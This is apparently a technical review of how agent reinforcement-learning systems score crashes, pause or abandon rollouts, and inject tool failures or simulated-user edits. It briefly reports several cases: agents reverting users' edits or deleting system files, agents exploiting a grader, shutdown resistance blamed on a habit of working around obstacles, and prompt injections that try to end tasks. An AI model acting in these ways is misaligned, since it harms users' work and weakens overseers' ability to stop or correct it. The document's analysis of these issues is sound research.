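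Scoring even a few crashes as failures can matter a lot when an agent has become good at its tasks. By the last step of the AppWorld run, the average reward was 0.997, so only about nine of 2,880 rollouts failed. If one rollout in a thousand had crashed and scored 0, there would have been about three more failures, and a quarter of all recorded failures would have been crashes rather than mistakes by the agent. In a group of 32 where the other 31 rollouts pass, a crash scored as 0 gets an advantage of −√31, or about −5.6.

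Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the server's software attributes each fault by a heuristic, which can be wrong in either direction, and that they didn't log how many rollouts the quarantine removed. The only related figure is that the software generating the model's text aborted no responses during the run, which doesn't measure crashes on the AppWorld server. They also didn't repeat the training with every quarantined rollout scored as a failure, which they would have needed to do to measure the quarantine's effect.

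Before the server was stabilised, training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73–74%. This improvement of 26 or 27 points is larger than the effect of any single part of the training method. The largest such effect was a 17.4-point loss from splitting each batch of rollouts into two updates.

This is good evidence that an unreliable environment can ruin a training run, but poor evidence about what agents learn from crashes. Pu and colleagues blame silent corruption of the environment, so many of the affected rollouts may have run to the end and been scored incorrectly. They can't separate the benefit of fewer false failures from that of fewer lost rollouts. They report only the scores of the earlier runs, so we can't tell whether those agents had also started to avoid whatever seemed to trigger a fault.

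### A small penalty that can grow

In their software experiment, Pu and colleagues treat crashes more harshly, giving them the same score of −0.2 as any other rollout without a usable patch. They don't say whether a crash caused by the server also gets −0.2, or whether the quarantine removes it first.

Even a small penalty for crashing may have a large effect, because the trainer may divide each software advantage by the group's standard deviation, as it does in the AppWorld run. Suppose the agent can't solve a task, and 15 rollouts submit a wrong patch while one crashes. If the crash scored 0, all 16 rewards would be equal and the agent would learn nothing from the group. If it scored −0.2, the standard deviation would be only about 0.05, so the crash would get an advantage of about −3.9 and each wrong patch would get about +0.26.

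A crash would also get −3.9 in a group where the other 15 rollouts all passed. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference between them, so a crash that loses 0.2 on a hopeless task is penalized as much as one that loses the entire reward on an easy task.

As concluded earlier, an agent that always fails a task loses nothing by being interrupted if the interruption scores 0. Under the software rule it does lose something, and the update can strongly discourage whatever it was doing at the time. Groups in which every attempt fails may be common early in training, since the model failed all four of its attempts on 56% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before training.

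The agent can avoid some of these penalties by doing its job better, for example by checking that its patch applies. If server faults also score −0.2, the agent can do little to avoid those penalties. They would add noise to the update, and on the hardest tasks they could make up most of it.

### What the code audit found

The published rules all come from teams that thought the problem worth writing about. Masters and colleagues looked at what common software does when nobody has added a special rule. All 50 repositories in their audit had updates from the past year and contained the code that calculates their own results. In April 2026 they froze each repository at one version and searched it for seven patterns:

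- An error in the reward function becomes a reward of 0.
- A filter discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward.
- The software saves results only after a clean exit, so an interrupted task vanishes from the record.
- The reported average includes only the rollouts that reached the scoring stage.
- An error in a tool call discards the whole rollout, including the turns that the agent had already completed.
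- When an AI judge gives an unreadable answer, the software enters a fixed score, often 0.
- The developers select examples for later supervised training by their scores, which carries any scoring errors into the next model.

They then rated each repository from 0, for software that reports every failure next to its results, to 3, for software in which hidden failures change the headline number. No repository got a 0. Of the 15 reinforcement-learning libraries in the sample, three got a 3 and the other 12 got a 2.

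These ratings measure how well a reader of the results could detect failures, but they don't directly measure whether an agent loses reward when its rollout crashes. Software that silently drops every crashed rollout gets a bad rating, even though the agent loses no reward. Masters and colleagues also picked the repositories by category rather than at random, so we can't use the ratings to estimate what share of all training has these problems.

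The trainer can penalise a crash directly only if the failure is turned into a score. Saving results only after a clean exit mostly distorts what papers report. Scoring errors as zero causes more trouble when the trainer also filters out groups with equal rewards, which have advantages of zero anyway. The filter removes a group if all eight rollouts of a task pass, but keeps it if seven pass and an error turns the eighth into a 0. As an agent masters more tasks, a larger share of the remaining groups will be there only because of an error.

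For the training libraries, the audit describes the following behaviour:

| Library | What goes wrong | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | The reward function raises an error | Enters 0 and includes it in the group mean |
| verl and RL-Factory | Scoring takes too long in the part called PRIME | Enters 0 |
| open-r1 | The sandbox service that runs the agent's code raises an error | Enters 0 for every program in the batch |
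| MATPO | A tool server or an AI judge fails | Enters 0 |
| TRL and ms-swift | A reward function returns nothing | Adds up the other reward functions and ignores the missing one |
| Trinity-RFT | A rollout times out | Marks it as failed, but passes it on to training without checking the mark |
| OpenRLHF | A remote reward model fails | Records no reward |
| rllm | An attempt produces no valid rollout | Drops it and leaves it out of the training record |

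TRL and ms-swift ignore a missing reward when they sum a rollout's rewards, but they don't necessarily discard the rollout. If a task has only one reward function, as most coding tasks do, no rewards are left to sum, so the total can be 0, the same as for any other failure.

In Verifiers, the damage depends on which function fails. If the function that scores a single rollout raises an error, only that rollout gets a false 0. If the function that scores the whole group fails, every rollout gets a 0 from it. When that function is the only source of reward, all the advantages are zero and the error only wastes the group. Similarly, the open-r1 error does the least harm when the failed batch contains whole groups and the most when it contains parts of several.

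In their audit of Trinity-RFT, Masters and colleagues show that failed rollouts can reach the training code unnoticed. They don't trace what reward those rollouts carry when they arrive, so this is not a confirmed case of crashes being scored as 0.

Even on a single benchmark, the result of a crash depends on the software. If a container times out during the tests for a SWE-bench task, the official code counts the task as failed. Masters and colleagues describe how SWE-agent, a popular program for running such tasks, can instead remove the task from the results before grading. Verifiers may recover by retrying, but an error that gets through is scored as 0.

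### Defaults and what developers actually run

The audit is consistent with the published rules because developers often change the libraries they use. Du and colleagues built on verl, as did Pu and colleagues, and GLM-5's developers used slime, another library in the audit. All three teams added their own rules for excluding crashed rollouts. A small team that uses a library unmodified is more likely to get the default behaviour, perhaps without knowing it.

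Adding an exclusion rule later is not always simple, because the rule has to catch the error before the library converts it into a number. After that, a crash and a wrong answer are both recorded as zero, and the trainer would have to check the logs to tell them apart.

The findings describe the code as it stood in April 2026, and the maintainers may have fixed some of these problems since. By the time of the audit, verl's maintainers had already closed a report about errors in the part that runs agents, though a closed report doesn't always mean a fix. Related reports for OpenRLHF and rllm were still open. Finding out how a particular training run treated crashes requires the exact version of the library and any changes the developers made to it.

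### Which crashes reach the update as losses

Under a rule like the AppWorld quarantine, the crashes that reduce reward are mostly ones the agent caused. If the software attributes faults correctly, this is the clearest case of a crash that both depends on the agent's behaviour and reduces its reward. The most obvious way for the agent to avoid these crashes is to write better code, which is also what the designers want.

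The zeros from library defaults, by contrast, are mostly noise, because an agent has no influence over a judge that stops responding or a tool server that goes down. Most of the errors in the audit happen during scoring, when the agent has usually finished.

Timeouts during scoring are an exception, because slow code is more likely to cause them. Sandbox crashes caused by the agent's program during testing are another. Training can then favour code that runs faster or uses fewer resources, but the agent has little opportunity to protect itself at this stage, especially where the tests run in a separate sandbox, as in the system Yan and colleagues describe.

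No developer discussed here reports how many crashes go undetected and are scored 0. Kuaishou's corrupted verdicts suggest that false failures can be common when a system has undetected faults, but they were errors in the results, not crashes, and the agent had no obvious way to prevent them.

The rules that exclude every sandbox failure, even those the agent caused, remove the pressure to avoid crashes and can even favor approaches that crash. Suppose an agent has two ways of approaching a task, which it uses equally often, and each solves the task half the time. Only the second ever crashes the sandbox, which it does in half of its failures, perhaps because it keeps starting new processes when it gets stuck. If the trainer drops those crashes, the second approach passes in two-thirds of its remaining rollouts, compared with half for the first.

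The group mean is then 0.571 on average. Per attempt, the first approach has an average advantage of −0.071 and the second +0.071, even though both solve the same number of tasks. If crashes scored 0, neither approach would have an advantage. Pu and colleagues warn of this bias, noting that dropping a fault the agent caused makes its group look better than it was.

The effect is limited because training discards every rollout in which the agent crashes the sandbox, so it never directly reinforces the command that caused the crash. It can reinforce only the approach that sometimes leads to a crash, through the rollouts in which that approach worked.

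## Rollouts paused, resumed or abandoned by the training system

Training systems also stop rollouts on purpose, probably far more often than crashes interrupt them. They usually do this because a few slow rollouts are holding up a whole batch, which is known as the straggler problem. In a production run at Alibaba that Gao and colleagues describe, the longest response in each step was more than five times the average length, peaking at nine times. The rollout with the most turns had over 40 times the average number of turns.

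Asynchronous training shortens the wait. One part of the system keeps generating rollouts while another updates the model as soon as enough of them have finished. But in the Alibaba run, the trainer still spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting, and the longest iteration took an hour and a half.

It also means that long rollouts soon come from an outdated version of the model. Training can become unstable if too much of the data is stale in this way. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studies the worst outcome, an abrupt and severe drop in average reward. The system therefore has to keep loading new weights into the machines that generate text, and many rollouts are only half finished each time it does.

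### Pausing a rollout and continuing it

Gao and colleagues' system, *RollArt*, handles a weight update as follows:

1. The trainer waits until it has a full batch of finished and scored rollouts.
2. The system stops accepting requests for new text, but keeps the unfinished rollouts.
3. The machines that generate text load the latest weights.
4. They start accepting requests again.
5. For each unfinished rollout, the model reads the whole text so far and rebuilds its cache. The agent then carries on from where it stopped.
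6. Meanwhile, the trainer uses the batch from step 1 to calculate the next update.

The cache in step 5, usually called the KV cache, holds intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. These results depend on the weights, so an update makes them out of date. Rebuilding them is fairly quick, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. The pause in generation while the new weights arrived was also short, at 1.4 to 9.6 seconds for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

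Upstage's system also rebuilds the cache, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a system that instead saves the cache token by token and reuses it under the new weights, so the new version of the model continues from intermediate results that an older version calculated. DeepSeek also trains and generates on the same processors, so its rollouts have to wait for the whole training phase. The system can halt them after any token, even mid-sentence.

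The same machinery protects rollouts when the cluster's scheduler preempts them, giving their processors to another job. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's previous generation of models, says that the scheduler may preempt any running task at any time. The system adds each token to a permanent log as soon as the model writes it. After a preemption, the system loads the saved cache and continues the rollout. If a hardware failure has destroyed the cache, the model rebuilds it from the logged tokens.

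Other systems use this method to move rollouts between machines. *RLBoost* (2025) describes training on cheap, preemptible machines. A manager collects tokens as they are generated, and when a machine is lost, another one processes the prompt and partial answer and continues generating. *TAILROLL* (2026) describes moving rollouts away from busy machines, but the system cancels the move if a rollout is within 512 tokens of its budget, since finishing it in place would take less work.

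An agent's rollout also includes the files and running programs in its sandbox. DeepSeek keeps the sandbox during a preemption and logs every command with its result. When the interrupted training program restarts, it reissues the rollout's earlier commands, but the sandbox service returns the logged results instead of running the commands again. Running them again could change the sandbox, for example by adding the same line to a file twice. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek moved the software that controls the agent off the preemptible machines, so the system can suspend the whole rollout and resume it later with its state intact.

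### Continue, finish or abandon

When a rollout continues under new weights, several versions of the model produce different parts of it. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes systems that swap the weights while the model is still writing a response, so a single response can come from more than one version. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that its training system sends new weights to the machines that generate rollouts after a fixed number of updates, and that the model may change several times during one rollout.

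*Laminar* (2025) avoids mixing versions by letting each machine finish its current rollouts under the old weights before it loads new ones. *Maco-RL*, by Zhang and colleagues, instead pauses the system to load new weights, discards any unfinished rollouts and starts new ones with the new model. It does this after every three updates in the first training stage and every two in the second.

| Source | Unfinished rollouts at a weight update | Rule for stale data |
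|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | continue under the new weights | aborts a rollout that began under too old a version |
| *GLM-5* | continue under the new weights | drops a rollout that began under too old a version |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | continue under the new weights | requires enough fresh tokens and masks the stale ones |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | continue, with the old cache | limits the share of stale data and masks very stale tokens |
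| *Laminar* | finish under the old weights | no fixed limit |
| Zhang and colleagues | discarded | drops finished rollouts that have become too old |

AReaL, a fully asynchronous system from 2025, checks the age of the model version only when a rollout starts. *Relax* (2026) reports that AReaL made training up to 2.77 times as fast. Gao and colleagues built their own version of AReaL, which learned faster at first but took about as long to reach the target score as a simpler system that finished every rollout with the same weights that started it. They attribute this to long rollouts that had become too stale.

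### How old is too old

To see how the rules differ, suppose an agent writes 60,000 tokens while the model goes from version 10 to version 15, with 10,000 tokens from each version. The trainer is now at version 15 and allows a lag of up to three versions.

- The GLM-5 rule compares the current version with the oldest one in the rollout. The lag is five, so the trainer drops the whole rollout.
- *RollArt* would have aborted it earlier, when version 14 arrived, after 40,000 tokens.
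- Upstage's rule looks at each token separately. The 40,000 tokens from versions 12 to 15 are fresh, which is 67% of the total. If the required share is 60%, the trainer uses the rollout but masks the first 20,000 tokens.

Upstage's developers chose their rule because dropping a long rollout wastes all the computing that went into it. But under this rule, the opening of a long rollout gets no feedback. If the agent chose its approach to a bug in those first 20,000 tokens, the update can't directly reinforce that choice, even if the patch passes.

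A rollout can also become too old after it has finished. *Stale but Stable* divides the lag into the versions that pass while the model is writing and those that pass while the finished rollout waits in a queue. *StaleFlow* (2026) describes a system that tries to prevent this by checking, before a rollout starts, whether its model version would break the age limit.

Age is only a rough measure of whether a rollout is still useful, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out. The trainers for GLM-5 and Solar Open 2 therefore also check how much each token's probability has changed since the model wrote it. They divide the token's probability under the current model by its original probability, and mask the token if the ratio falls outside a set range. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, for example, a token whose probability had dropped from 0.5 to 0.3 would have a ratio of 0.6 and would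 not count.

None of these rules lowers a rollout's reward. They only determine how much of the rollout the trainer learns from.

### Why restarting favours short rollouts

The simplest way to handle an interruption is to discard the partial rollout and start again. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this mathematically incorrect, because short answers are more likely to finish without being interrupted. Restarting interrupted rollouts therefore makes the finished answers shorter on average than those the model would naturally write, and the report warns that the model will then tend to write shorter answers.

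The size of the effect depends on the risk of interruption. In the earlier example, with a risk of 0.1% per step, 95.1% of 50-step rollouts finished but only 60.6% of 500-step rollouts did. If an agent produces each length half the time, and the system restarts every interrupted rollout from the beginning until one finishes, 61% of the finished rollouts will be 50 steps long.

This distorts training when a rollout's length is related to its success. If long and short rollouts pass equally often, and the trainer uses the group mean as its baseline, both have an average advantage of zero however many of each there are, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer short ones. But suppose one approach succeeds half the time, taking 500 steps when it succeeds and 50 when it fails. Restarting loses more of its successes than its failures, so only 39% of its finished rollouts pass. Training would favour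 another approach that also succeeds half the time but always takes 50 steps, because its finished rollouts would still pass 50% of the time.

The error can also go the other way. An approach that succeeds quickly and fails slowly would appear to pass 61% of the time. But slow successes and quick failures are more worrying for software agents, because an agent that keeps testing and correcting its patch may need many steps to succeed.

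Saving the tokens avoids this problem, because long rollouts then survive interruptions as well as short rollouts do. DeepSeek's developers also mention restarting with the same random seed as a solution. If the software is fully deterministic, the model writes the same text again, so a long answer stays long. But the system has to generate that text twice, and for an agent, the sandbox would also have to behave identically.

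Zhang and colleagues discard unfinished rollouts at each weight update, which involves the same kind of selection. A short rollout is more likely to start and finish between two updates of the generating machines. But the average number of steps rose on all four kinds of task in their Qwen3.8-27B run, so any pressure towards short rollouts was weaker than whatever favoured longer ones.

Asynchronous training can favour short rollouts even if the system never discards any. The first rollouts all start together and the short ones finish first, so they fill the first batches. The effect fades once long rollouts arrive at a steady rate. To counter it, Upstage generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update. It then sorts the waiting rollouts by length, divides them into bins and draws one from each bin, so that every batch contains a range of lengths. DeepSeek can discard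 some of the short rollouts that finish early, and it limits how many rollouts from each dataset run at once.

DeepSeek also experimented with when to start new rollouts. When it added a whole batch after each update, the training metrics swung up and down. When it waited for every rollout of a task to finish before starting another task, the slowest rollout delayed the next task. It now starts a new task whenever enough rollouts have finished, whichever tasks they belong to.

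### How often it happens

Direct counts of pauses and abandoned rollouts are scarce, but the systems' settings give some idea of the numbers.

Pauses can be very common. *TAILROLL* describes a system that requests text in pieces of up to 512 tokens so that it can move a rollout to another machine between pieces. An answer of 30,000 tokens would stop and restart 58 times, nearly always on the same machine unless the system has a reason to move it. Each stop technically counts as an interruption-like event because it suspends the model before it has finished, but it has no effect on the rollout.

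Weight updates are less frequent. In *Laminar*, the model being trained typically goes through fewer than three new versions during a rollout. Its rollouts finish under their original weights, but rollouts of that length would typically pause no more than twice in a system that paused for every new version. *RollArt* normally allows a lag of only one version, so it lets a rollout continue through one weight update and aborts it at the next.

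Gao and colleagues don't report how many rollouts they abort for being too old. When they allowed a lag of more than one version, they aborted fewer rollouts and training steps ran up to 1.22 times as fast, which suggests that the aborts took a noticeable amount of time. But a limit of two versions slightly slowed progress towards the target score late in training, so they kept the limit at one.

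The number of surplus rollouts can be much higher. In one experiment on mathematics problems, Gao and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 32 to 36 and the number of rollouts per task from 8 to 12, for a total of 432 rollouts. Generation became 1.62 times as fast because the system could stop once it had enough rollouts. If it still needed only the original 256, it could have terminated up to 176 rollouts, or 41% of those it started.

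Zhang and colleagues' settings imply a similar upper limit. In their later runs, the trainer uses 64 groups of eight rollouts between weight updates to the generating machines, while the scheduler appears to let up to 112 groups start. If it always started 112, 48 of them, or 43%, would never be used in training. Some would be unfinished when the new weights arrived, and others would expire in the queue or fail for other reasons. The actual share could be much lower, because the scheduler can start fewer groups.

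These figures are for particular designs and can't be averaged into a general rate. But they do suggest that a long rollout in asynchronous training is more likely to be paused than to crash, since sandboxes rarely failed in Amazon's ordinary runs.

### What the agent can notice

A language model gets information about its rollout from the text in its context, and it doesn't experience the time between tokens. If the system saves every token and continues after the last one, the text contains no sign of the pause, however long it lasted. DeepSeek's stated aim is for rollouts to resume "as if never stopped".

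Changing the weights during a rollout could leave a faint trace. The new version might write in a slightly different style, and in DeepSeek's system it also works from a cache that the old version produced. The agent might conceivably detect this mismatch, but only after the update, when it can do nothing about it in that rollout.

An agent is more likely to detect a pause from its sandbox. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual actions, points out that feeding the text back into a model doesn't restore its exact internal state, and that restoring the text or the internal state doesn't restore the outside environment. After a long pause, an agent might find that the clock has jumped forward, a login has expired, a download has lost its connection or a program has timed out.

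Even then, the agent would have trouble telling what had happened. Sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model, so a gap of a few minutes between two commands could mean that the scheduler took the processors away or that the model was slow. Web sessions also expire for ordinary reasons.

As with other stops, an agent can learn from a pause it can't perceive if some behaviour makes pauses less harmful. If a pause has no consequences, the agent learns nothing about it. The system might suspend an agent and replace its weights in thousands of rollouts without giving it any practice in accepting interruption, because the agent has no sign in those rollouts that it was interrupted.

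### When an interruption can cost reward

A rollout that pauses and resumes can still earn the full reward, so training doesn't push the agent to make pauses less likely, even if the agent could. A rollout that the system abandons loses its reward, but the trainer leaves it out of the update, so it doesn't count as a failure. At most, the agent learns more from the kinds of rollout that tend to finish.

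An agent can still lose its reward if a pause breaks something the task depends on. For example, if a login expires while the agent is suspended and the agent can't log in again, the rollout may fail its tests and score 0 like any other failure. A rollout could also run out of time if the pause counts toward its wall-clock limit. In both cases the agent can reduce the risk without interfering with the scheduler, for instance by checking that a connection is still open.

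Zhang and colleagues' rule for stopping the last rollout of a group early may be another exception. If their 20% deduction for exceeding a budget also applies to these rollouts, an agent can lose reward because its rollout was slower than the other seven in the group.

DeepSeek takes great care to make its own interruptions harmless, but if an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the rollout as failed and sends what *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls a "repercussion" signal to the training software. Its agents have deleted essential programs, damaged system files and removed the file system they were working in. Unlike preemptions, these crashes depend on what the agent does, so training can discourage the commands that cause them.

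## Deliberate interference and human intervention

Crashes, limits and weight updates interrupt agents as a side effect of training at scale. Developers can also disturb an agent on purpose, for example by making its tools fail or having a simulated user change its files while it works. Some do this to prepare agents for unreliable tools and changeable users, but more often developers try to build environments that behave the same way every time.

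### How models build training environments

Agents train on thousands of different tasks, far more than people could easily set up by hand, so developers have models build the environments. *GLM-5* describes a pipeline that turned real bug reports and feature requests into more than 10,000 software environments, drawn from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages:

1. The developers collect issues from real projects, each with the code change that resolved it. Rules and a language model filter out the poor ones.
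2. Software built on a framework called RepoLaunch works out how to install each repository, builds an environment for it and generates the commands that run its tests.
3. A language model writes code to read the test results. This identifies the tests that fail before the human fix and pass after it, along with the tests that pass both times.

The terminal tasks need even less human work. A model drafts new tasks from a set of real ones, and an agent turns each draft into a written task, a container and a test script. Another agent checks that the container image builds reliably, that the tests match the description and that the task has no easy shortcuts, and it repairs any problems. More than 90% of the containers built correctly. For a separate set of terminal tasks based on web pages, one agent writes each task, runs a validation script on it and revises it until every check passes.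 Tasks that never pass stay out of the training set.

Checks like these can screen out unstable environments, because random failures make the results inconsistent. A test that fails half the time whatever the code does has a one in four chance of failing before the change and passing after it, which would make it look like a genuine test of the fix. If a pipeline repeats the comparison three times and requires that result each time, the chance falls to one in 64. A strict pipeline would reject an environment with a tool that failed at random, or a simulated user who sometimes deleted a file, for the same reason.

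Testing a finished fix can still miss rare faults, because it usually takes much less time than an agent's rollout. If each step has a 0.1% risk of a fault, a five-step check has about a 0.5% chance of encountering one, compared with 9.5% for a 100-step rollout.

Automatic construction makes interference uncommon by default but also easy for designers to add after the checks. One change to the software that passes tool results to the agent can affect thousands of environments at once.

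The developers of Alibaba's research agent, which searches the web, took several steps to keep disturbances out of its training. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), they worried that slow or failing web services would corrupt the rollouts and make it unclear whether a poor result was the agent's fault. They put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. This layer stores earlier results, limits the rate of requests, retries calls that time out and switches to a backup search service if the first one fails. For quick experiments, they replaced the web with an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2024, and they used the real web only for the final training. They concluded that data quality and a stable environment matter more than the choice of learning algorithm.

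In many environments, nothing happens while the agent is thinking. *ARE* (2025), which describes a Meta platform for building agent environments, notes that SWE-bench and the customer-service benchmark τ-bench both pause the world while the agent works. Nobody can change a file or send a new message in the meantime.

### A simulated user who edits the agent's files

OpenAI's training of its Codex coding agents is the clearest exception. The agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting or overwriting data, when they came across edits a user had made during the rollout. To correct this, OpenAI used a "user model" that made edits conflicting with the agent's work during reinforcement learning, and gave the agent positive reinforcement if it did not revert them (*GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, 2025).

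In OpenAI's test of whether agents preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. The models differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement. The system card gives no figure for how often the simulated user intervened or how much the reward for leaving the user's edits alone counted relative to the reward for finishing the task.

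An edit like this doesn't end or suspend the rollout, so it isn't an interruption-like event. But of the disturbances that developers have put into training, it is the closest to a person taking over the controls, and the designers rewarded the agent for accepting it. An agent might also have earned the reward by locking a file so that the user couldn't edit it, since there would then be no edits to revert. That depends on the agent's permissions and how the grader handled such cases.

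OpenAI used the same training for a later model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds that the command-line version of Codex now has extra prompting to make the model ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to ignore prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. Some of the attacks in the test set try to make the agent terminate its current coding task, and the desired behaviour is to carry on. OpenAI presumably wants the model to consider who is giving the instruction, since a user, unlike a web page, is entitled to stop the agent. The model ignored every attack in the test, and its two predecessors ignored 98%. The system card doesn't specify whether the training data also included attempts to end the task.

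Most simulated users in training only talk, which gives agents practice in dealing with people but not in being stopped by them. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) arranges these users from cooperative ones with a clear task to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones. In *UserRL* (2025), a language model plays a user who converses with the agent over several turns. Agents trained this way sometimes did better with real people than with simulated ones, because people naturally offered guidance. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a less helpful user, who leaves out information that the reward depends on and that the agent can ask for.

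### Tools that fail on purpose

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its model on more than 10,000 environments from over 20 domains and deliberately added disturbances to them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) divides the disturbances into two kinds. Instruction noise makes the simulated user's requests ambiguous or variable, and tool noise makes tools fail, respond inconsistently or return only part of a result.

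Like the others, Meituan's developers took care to avoid accidental faults. They started each environment with a chain of tools known to work and added a new tool only if everything it depended on was already in place. Otherwise, inconsistent data could make a correct solution fail and give the agent a negative reward. They also limited the deliberate noise so that it could make a task harder but not impossible.

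Training began with mild noise. The developers measured the gap between the agent's performance with and without noise on the same tasks, and increased the difficulty and variety of the noise once the agent coped well enough. They compared the result with a model trained without noise on two benchmarks of tool use:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
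|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training with noise narrowed the gap between clean and noisy conditions from 15.3 points to 8.8 on VitaBench, and from 24.9 to 21.1 on τ²-Bench. Ordinary training had improved the agent's τ²-Bench performance a lot under clean conditions but only slightly under noisy ones, which suggests that agents don't learn to handle failures well unless they encounter them in training. The report gives no rate for the noise.

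In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the researchers made tool calls fail at random, with a probability that they varied from 0% to 10%. A failed call returned a message that the tool was unavailable. The reward stayed the same. The lower failure rates hardly changed the final success rate. At 10%, a 3-billion-parameter model learned more slowly and less steadily, because it completed fewer rollouts successfully and so had less reward to learn from.

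If each call fails independently 10% of the time, an agent that makes 20 calls in a rollout has an 88% chance of meeting at least one error, compared with 18% at a failure rate of 1%. Retrying nearly always works, since three attempts in a row fail only once in a thousand times. The agent can't change the failure rate, but it can change how many calls it makes.

Other designers base the failures they introduce on records of real ones. For *Agent-Reflex* (2026), researchers ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 (13.8%) were errors. Some of these errors were probably the agents' own fault, such as calls with invalid arguments, so the 13.8% is not a rate of infrastructure failure. The researchers sorted the errors into eight families and inserted them at random into new environments, over-representing rare families so that the agent would see enough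 of each. They kept a disturbed task only if recovery was possible.

*PALADIN* (2025) adds failures to recordings of agents using tools. Each recording is cut at the point of failure, and GPT-5 writes the actions that would recover from it. This produced more than 50,000 examples. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) starts from errors that the agent makes during training. A separate model writes a realistic error message, and the agent practises correcting its mistake from there.

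With one exception, the agent in this work succeeds by getting past the failure. That is useful when a search service goes down, but it could also reinforce the habit of working around whatever stands in the way, which Palisade Research blamed for resistance to shutdown. If every disturbance in training has a solution, the agent is never rewarded for giving up. The exception is *Bench2Robust* (2026), where the right response may be to retry, switch to another tool or recognise that no path will work, so an agent can practise accepting that it can't continue. Even so, an agent might treat a broken tool differently from a person who wants it to stop.

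### Events and changes of mind

Meta's platform allows the simulated world to change while the agent is working. Gaia2, the benchmark built on it, imitates a smartphone with apps for email, messages and a calendar. According to *Gaia2* (2026), the simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so events may occur before a slow agent acts. Notifications reach the agent just before its next turn. In one example, the agent is searching the chat app for a password from the user's mother when she sends it by email. The agent has to notice the email, abandon its search and forward the password to the user's father.

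One group of scenarios adds noise. By default, 10% of tool calls fail and about ten random events arrive each minute, such as messages from people unconnected to the task. The agent has to retry the failed calls and ignore the irrelevant events. It passes if its changes to the apps match those in the reference solution, with the right timing where that matters.

Gaia2 is an evaluation, so these disturbances don't train agents by themselves. But Meta also designed the platform for reinforcement learning, and *ARE* mentions training experiments in which agents learned to exploit the grader. It doesn't specify whether those experiments included noise.

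People also interrupt agents to change their instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 165 web tasks. The simulated user starts with a request that is incomplete, mistaken or too detailed, then sends a correction partway through the task, by default at the 60% point. The interruption doesn't reset the agent or undo its work, and grading depends only on whether the agent did what the user finally wanted.

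These interruptions help the agent. When the user added a missing requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 without the message. The interruption turned a success into a failure in one case for that model, and in no more than five for any of the six models. The agent also needed few extra actions, though some models wrote much more text. If developers used such tasks for training, the agent would learn to pay attention to interruptions and perhaps to welcome them. But Zou and colleagues built their tasks so that the agent needs the new message to get the right answer, and a message that only tells the agent to stop doesn't help it in this way.

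| Source | Disturbance | How often | What counts as success | Response it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (training) | Conflicting edits by a simulated user | not given | Leaving the edits in place | accept |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (training) | Ambiguous requests, faulty tools | rises during training; no rate given | Completing the task | recover |
| *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning* (training) | Tool unavailable | 0–10% of calls | Completing the task | recover |
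| *Agent-Reflex* (training) | Eight families of tool error | set probability, not given | A solution that passes the checks | recover |
| *ARE* (evaluation) | Tool failures, irrelevant events | 10% of calls, ten events a minute | The right changes at the right time | recover or ignore |
| Zou and colleagues (evaluation) | The user changes the request | once, 60% of the way through by default | Meeting the final request | accept |

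None of the designers intended to reward an agent for preventing a disturbance. In most cases the agent also has no obvious way to prevent one, because the software that injects the failures usually sits between the agent and its tools. OpenAI's simulated user may be an exception, since it works on the same files as the agent.

### People in the training loop

These disturbances all come from software. People write the criteria for checking tasks, review data and supply examples. *GLM-5*, for instance, mentions expert answers that its developers used to make the model's writing style less mechanical. None of these accounts describes a person watching a training rollout and deciding to stop or correct the agent.

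People are unlikely to intervene often during training, because there are too many rollouts to watch. Meituan ran up to 32,000 environments at once. If each sandbox lasted about 17 minutes, the median at DeepSeek, looking at every rollout for one minute would take more than 1,800 people working without a break. A developer could inspect a small sample, but intervening in those rollouts would have little effect on the training update.

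Developers sometimes stop a whole training run when something goes wrong. This ends many rollouts at once, usually before they are scored, so nothing in them is reinforced or discouraged. The developers may then return to an earlier version of the model, as Zhang and colleagues did after their agents began to write malformed tool calls. This discards whatever the model learned after that version, and the model that continues training has no record of the stop.

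### Learning from users who press stop

In live products, people watch the agent work and can stop it at any time. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on customers' sessions with it. According to daily.dev, the company collects billions of tokens from these sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version about every five hours.

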